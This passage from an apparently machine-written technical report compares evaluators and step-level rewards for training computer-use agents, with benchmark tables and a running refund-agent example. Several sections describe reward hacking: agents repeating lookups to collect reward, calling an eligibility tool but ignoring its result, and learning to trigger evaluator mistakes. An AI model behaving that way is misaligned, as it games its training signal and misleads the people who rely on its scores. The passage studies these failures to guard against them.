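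Wan and colleagues also tried crediting steps individually, by adding each step's own score to the reward for the whole run. Test success for UI-TARS changed by −1.7 points in Chrome, +1.5 in presentations and −10.0 in operating-system tasks, and for Qwen3-VL-8B by −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3. They conclude that there was no consistent gain. One possible reason is that SeekJudge-9B misses two-thirds of error steps. Averaging over the run dilutes a wrong label, but here the label directly affects the reward for its step.

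### Crediting groups of actions

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, had more success with individual credit. Their evaluator uses what the agent wrote at each step to divide a finished run into groups of consecutive actions with the same purpose. It then judges whether each action worked and whether it helped the group's subgoal, and a fixed table turns the two answers into a score between 0 and 1. The evaluator scores each group the same way, and reviews the group scores once it has seen all of them.

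An action's final score is its own score multiplied by the group's. If the support agent fills in a refund form well but for the wrong order, each action might score 0.8 and the group 0, so every action gets 0. Adding the two scores would still give each action partial credit. On *CUARewardBench*, multiplying raised the share of bad steps that the evaluator marked as bad from 53.5% to 73.9%, but lowered the share of good steps it marked as good from 97.2% to 87.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.3%.

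In training, Shang and colleagues kept OSWorld's rules as the main reward and added the action scores at half weight:

advantage of an action = advantage of the run + 0.5 × advantage of the action's score

| Training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Success rate, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| Rules only | 30.4% |
| Rules plus SeekJudge's step scores | 31.4% |
| Rules plus adaptive-group scores | 34.5% |

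The step scores added 4.1 points to what the rules achieved alone, and the new method also did best in each of the three applications. These rates seem to cover all the tasks in each application, including those used for training, so we can't tell from them how well the improvement carries over to new tasks. Shang and colleagues also give single-run results, which are higher than the three-run averages for every method and application. Randomly picked runs would be unlikely to all beat the averages, so the averages are probably more reliable.

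On Wan and colleagues' labelled steps, this evaluator caught 57.2% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were errors. SeekJudge, with the same underlying model, caught 30.8% of the errors, and 44.0% of its flags were correct. Scores with many false alarms can evidently still help training, at least when the rules decide most of the reward.

### Rewards from fixed rules

*TRCA* uses no evaluator during training. It addresses a weakness of GRPO. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all the same, so the agent learns nothing from that group. At the start of training with a small model, 96.5% of runs failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language model found something useful in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs, such as a valid command or some progress on the task.

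Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 true-or-false rules for each environment, five of each type:

- Evidence rules reward an action that reveals something relevant, such as where an object is.
- Execution rules reward an action that completes part of the task.
- Invalidity rules penalise an action that is malformed, rejected or pointlessly repeated.

Code fills in the details of each task and checks every action against the rules. It then combines two rewards. One pays whenever a rule applies, and the other pays only the first time a useful condition is met:

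step reward = 0.2 × reward for every match + 0.8 × reward for first matches

The second part limits what an agent can gain by repeating itself. If the shop's agent were rewarded for every successful order lookup, it could get more reward by looking up the same order ten times. But rewarding only first matches lowered success from 92.0% to 88.3% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

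The table compares *TRCA* with GRPO, which uses only the final outcome, and with GraphGPO, which credits steps by how they relate to successful runs. WebShop is a simulated online shop. The numbers after ± are the spread over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 ± 1.3% | 71.4 ± 2.1% | 83.3 ± 2.1% | 75.0 ± 2.8% |
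| GraphGPO | 91.7 ± 0.4% | 75.5 ± 1.2% | 93.3 ± 1.2% | 80.3 ± 2.3% |
| *TRCA* | 92.0 ± 2.7% | 78.4 ± 1.6% | 94.5 ± 1.4% | 83.8 ± 1.6% |

*TRCA* improves on GRPO by a large margin. Its lead over GraphGPO is within the spread on ALFWorld and somewhat clearer on WebShop. It also learned faster than GRPO, reaching 69.2% on one type of household task after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400.

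Fixed rules suit environments like these, where the text output shows whether an action worked, but they can still reward the wrong thing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a required tool but ignore its output, for example by running a search and then guessing the answer. If the shop rewarded every call to the eligibility tool, its agent could learn to run the check and refund the customer regardless of the result. The stricter rule suggested earlier would prevent this by requiring a result of "eligible" for the same order.

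### When the agent learns what the evaluator approves

An evaluator can be good enough to measure an agent and still be a bad training target. Suppose 20% of an agent's runs are good, and the evaluator scores them 0.9. Another 2% are bad in an unusual way that the evaluator scores 1.0, and the remaining 78% get 0. The average score is 0.20, which equals the true success rate. The next table shows what happens if the shop generates more runs and keeps the one with the highest score.

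| Runs to choose from | Average score of the chosen run | Chosen run is good | Chosen run is bad but scores 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 20% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 71% | 15% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 52% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 13% | 87% |

Picking the highest-scoring run from a few candidates helps a lot, but picking from too many makes the results worse, even though the score keeps rising. Training can have a stronger effect than selection because it also makes the agent produce high-scoring runs more often. The agent can then learn to routinely do things that the evaluator wrongly scores highly, even if those scoring mistakes were rare before training.

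Wan and colleagues' training with CUAJudge showed signs of this. The table adds the other two evaluators and gives the changes in pass rates in percentage points. Each reward model and OSWorld's rules evaluated the same training runs of Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Reward used in training | Rise by the reward model | Rise by the rules | Reward model minus rules, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 → +17.7 |
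| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 → +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 → −13.9 |

Before training, CUAJudge passed fewer runs than the rules did. By the end it passed many more, although only the agent had changed. An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this. On Wan and colleagues' labelled runs, 72% to 79% of the runs that CUAJudge passed were real successes, depending on its model, compared with 69% for SeekJudge-9B. The rules may have missed some successes that CUAJudge passed, but this seems unlikely to explain a change of 25 points.

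Agents exploited the other two evaluators less, so this problem isn't inevitable. But resisting exploitation isn't enough to make a good reward: OS-Themis showed the smallest unexplained rise, yet the agents trained on it did worse on test tasks than those trained on SeekJudge. The results don't show whether step scores are easier or harder to exploit than run scores, because the three evaluators differ in several ways, and CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave only pass-or-fail verdicts.

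*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that repeatedly modified an agent to raise its score from an LLM evaluator. The agent's task was to find defects in code. Its score rose because its wording changed to suit the evaluator, while the precision of its findings stayed the same. The evaluator agreed with people on 80% of cases in the 15 directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% across the full set of 54 repositories.

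If the shop trains on step scores, it should keep a program that checks the final state as part of the reward. Shang and colleagues and *TRCA* both keep the final outcome in theirs. The shop should also score some runs with a check that never affects the reward, and stop training if the two measures diverge. People should read the highest-scoring runs as well as random ones, because an exploited weakness would show up first in the highest-scoring runs.

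### How much error each use tolerates

The entries below are judgements based on the arithmetic and experiments above, because none of these studies measured how much error each use can tolerate.

| Use | What it can tolerate | Most damaging error |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Many false alarms and missed errors, if people read the flags | Never flagging a certain kind of fault |
| Ranking agents | Moderate errors, if the shop corrects for them | Error rates that differ between agents |
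| Choosing among runs | Errors that affect all the candidates equally | Scoring a rare kind of bad run above good ones |
| Training | Random errors, and a constant bias within each task | Any mistake the agent can learn to trigger |
| Blocking an action | Very few errors of either kind | Letting an irreversible action through |

Debugging tolerates the most because a person checks each flag before anything changes.

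Choosing runs and training agents both depend on comparing attempts at the same task. An evaluator that scores every attempt 0.2 too high does no harm, because the order stays the same. In training, random errors mostly make the agent learn more slowly, but they matter more if every step gets its own credit.

Blocking needs the most accurate evaluator, because the evaluator has to decide before the action happens and nobody corrects its mistakes. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 refunds and skips the check on 10 of them. With SeekJudge-9B's error rates, a blocker would stop about 3 of the 10 and hold up about 46 of the 990 proper refunds. If it judged all 20 steps of every run, it would interrupt 61% of faultless runs. Its false-alarm rate would have to be under 0.26% per step to keep that below 5%. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 1,440 faultless steps with no false alarms.

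It makes more sense to block only a few irreversible actions and to use code where a rule is clear. Where no rule applies, the evaluator can send doubtful cases to a person.
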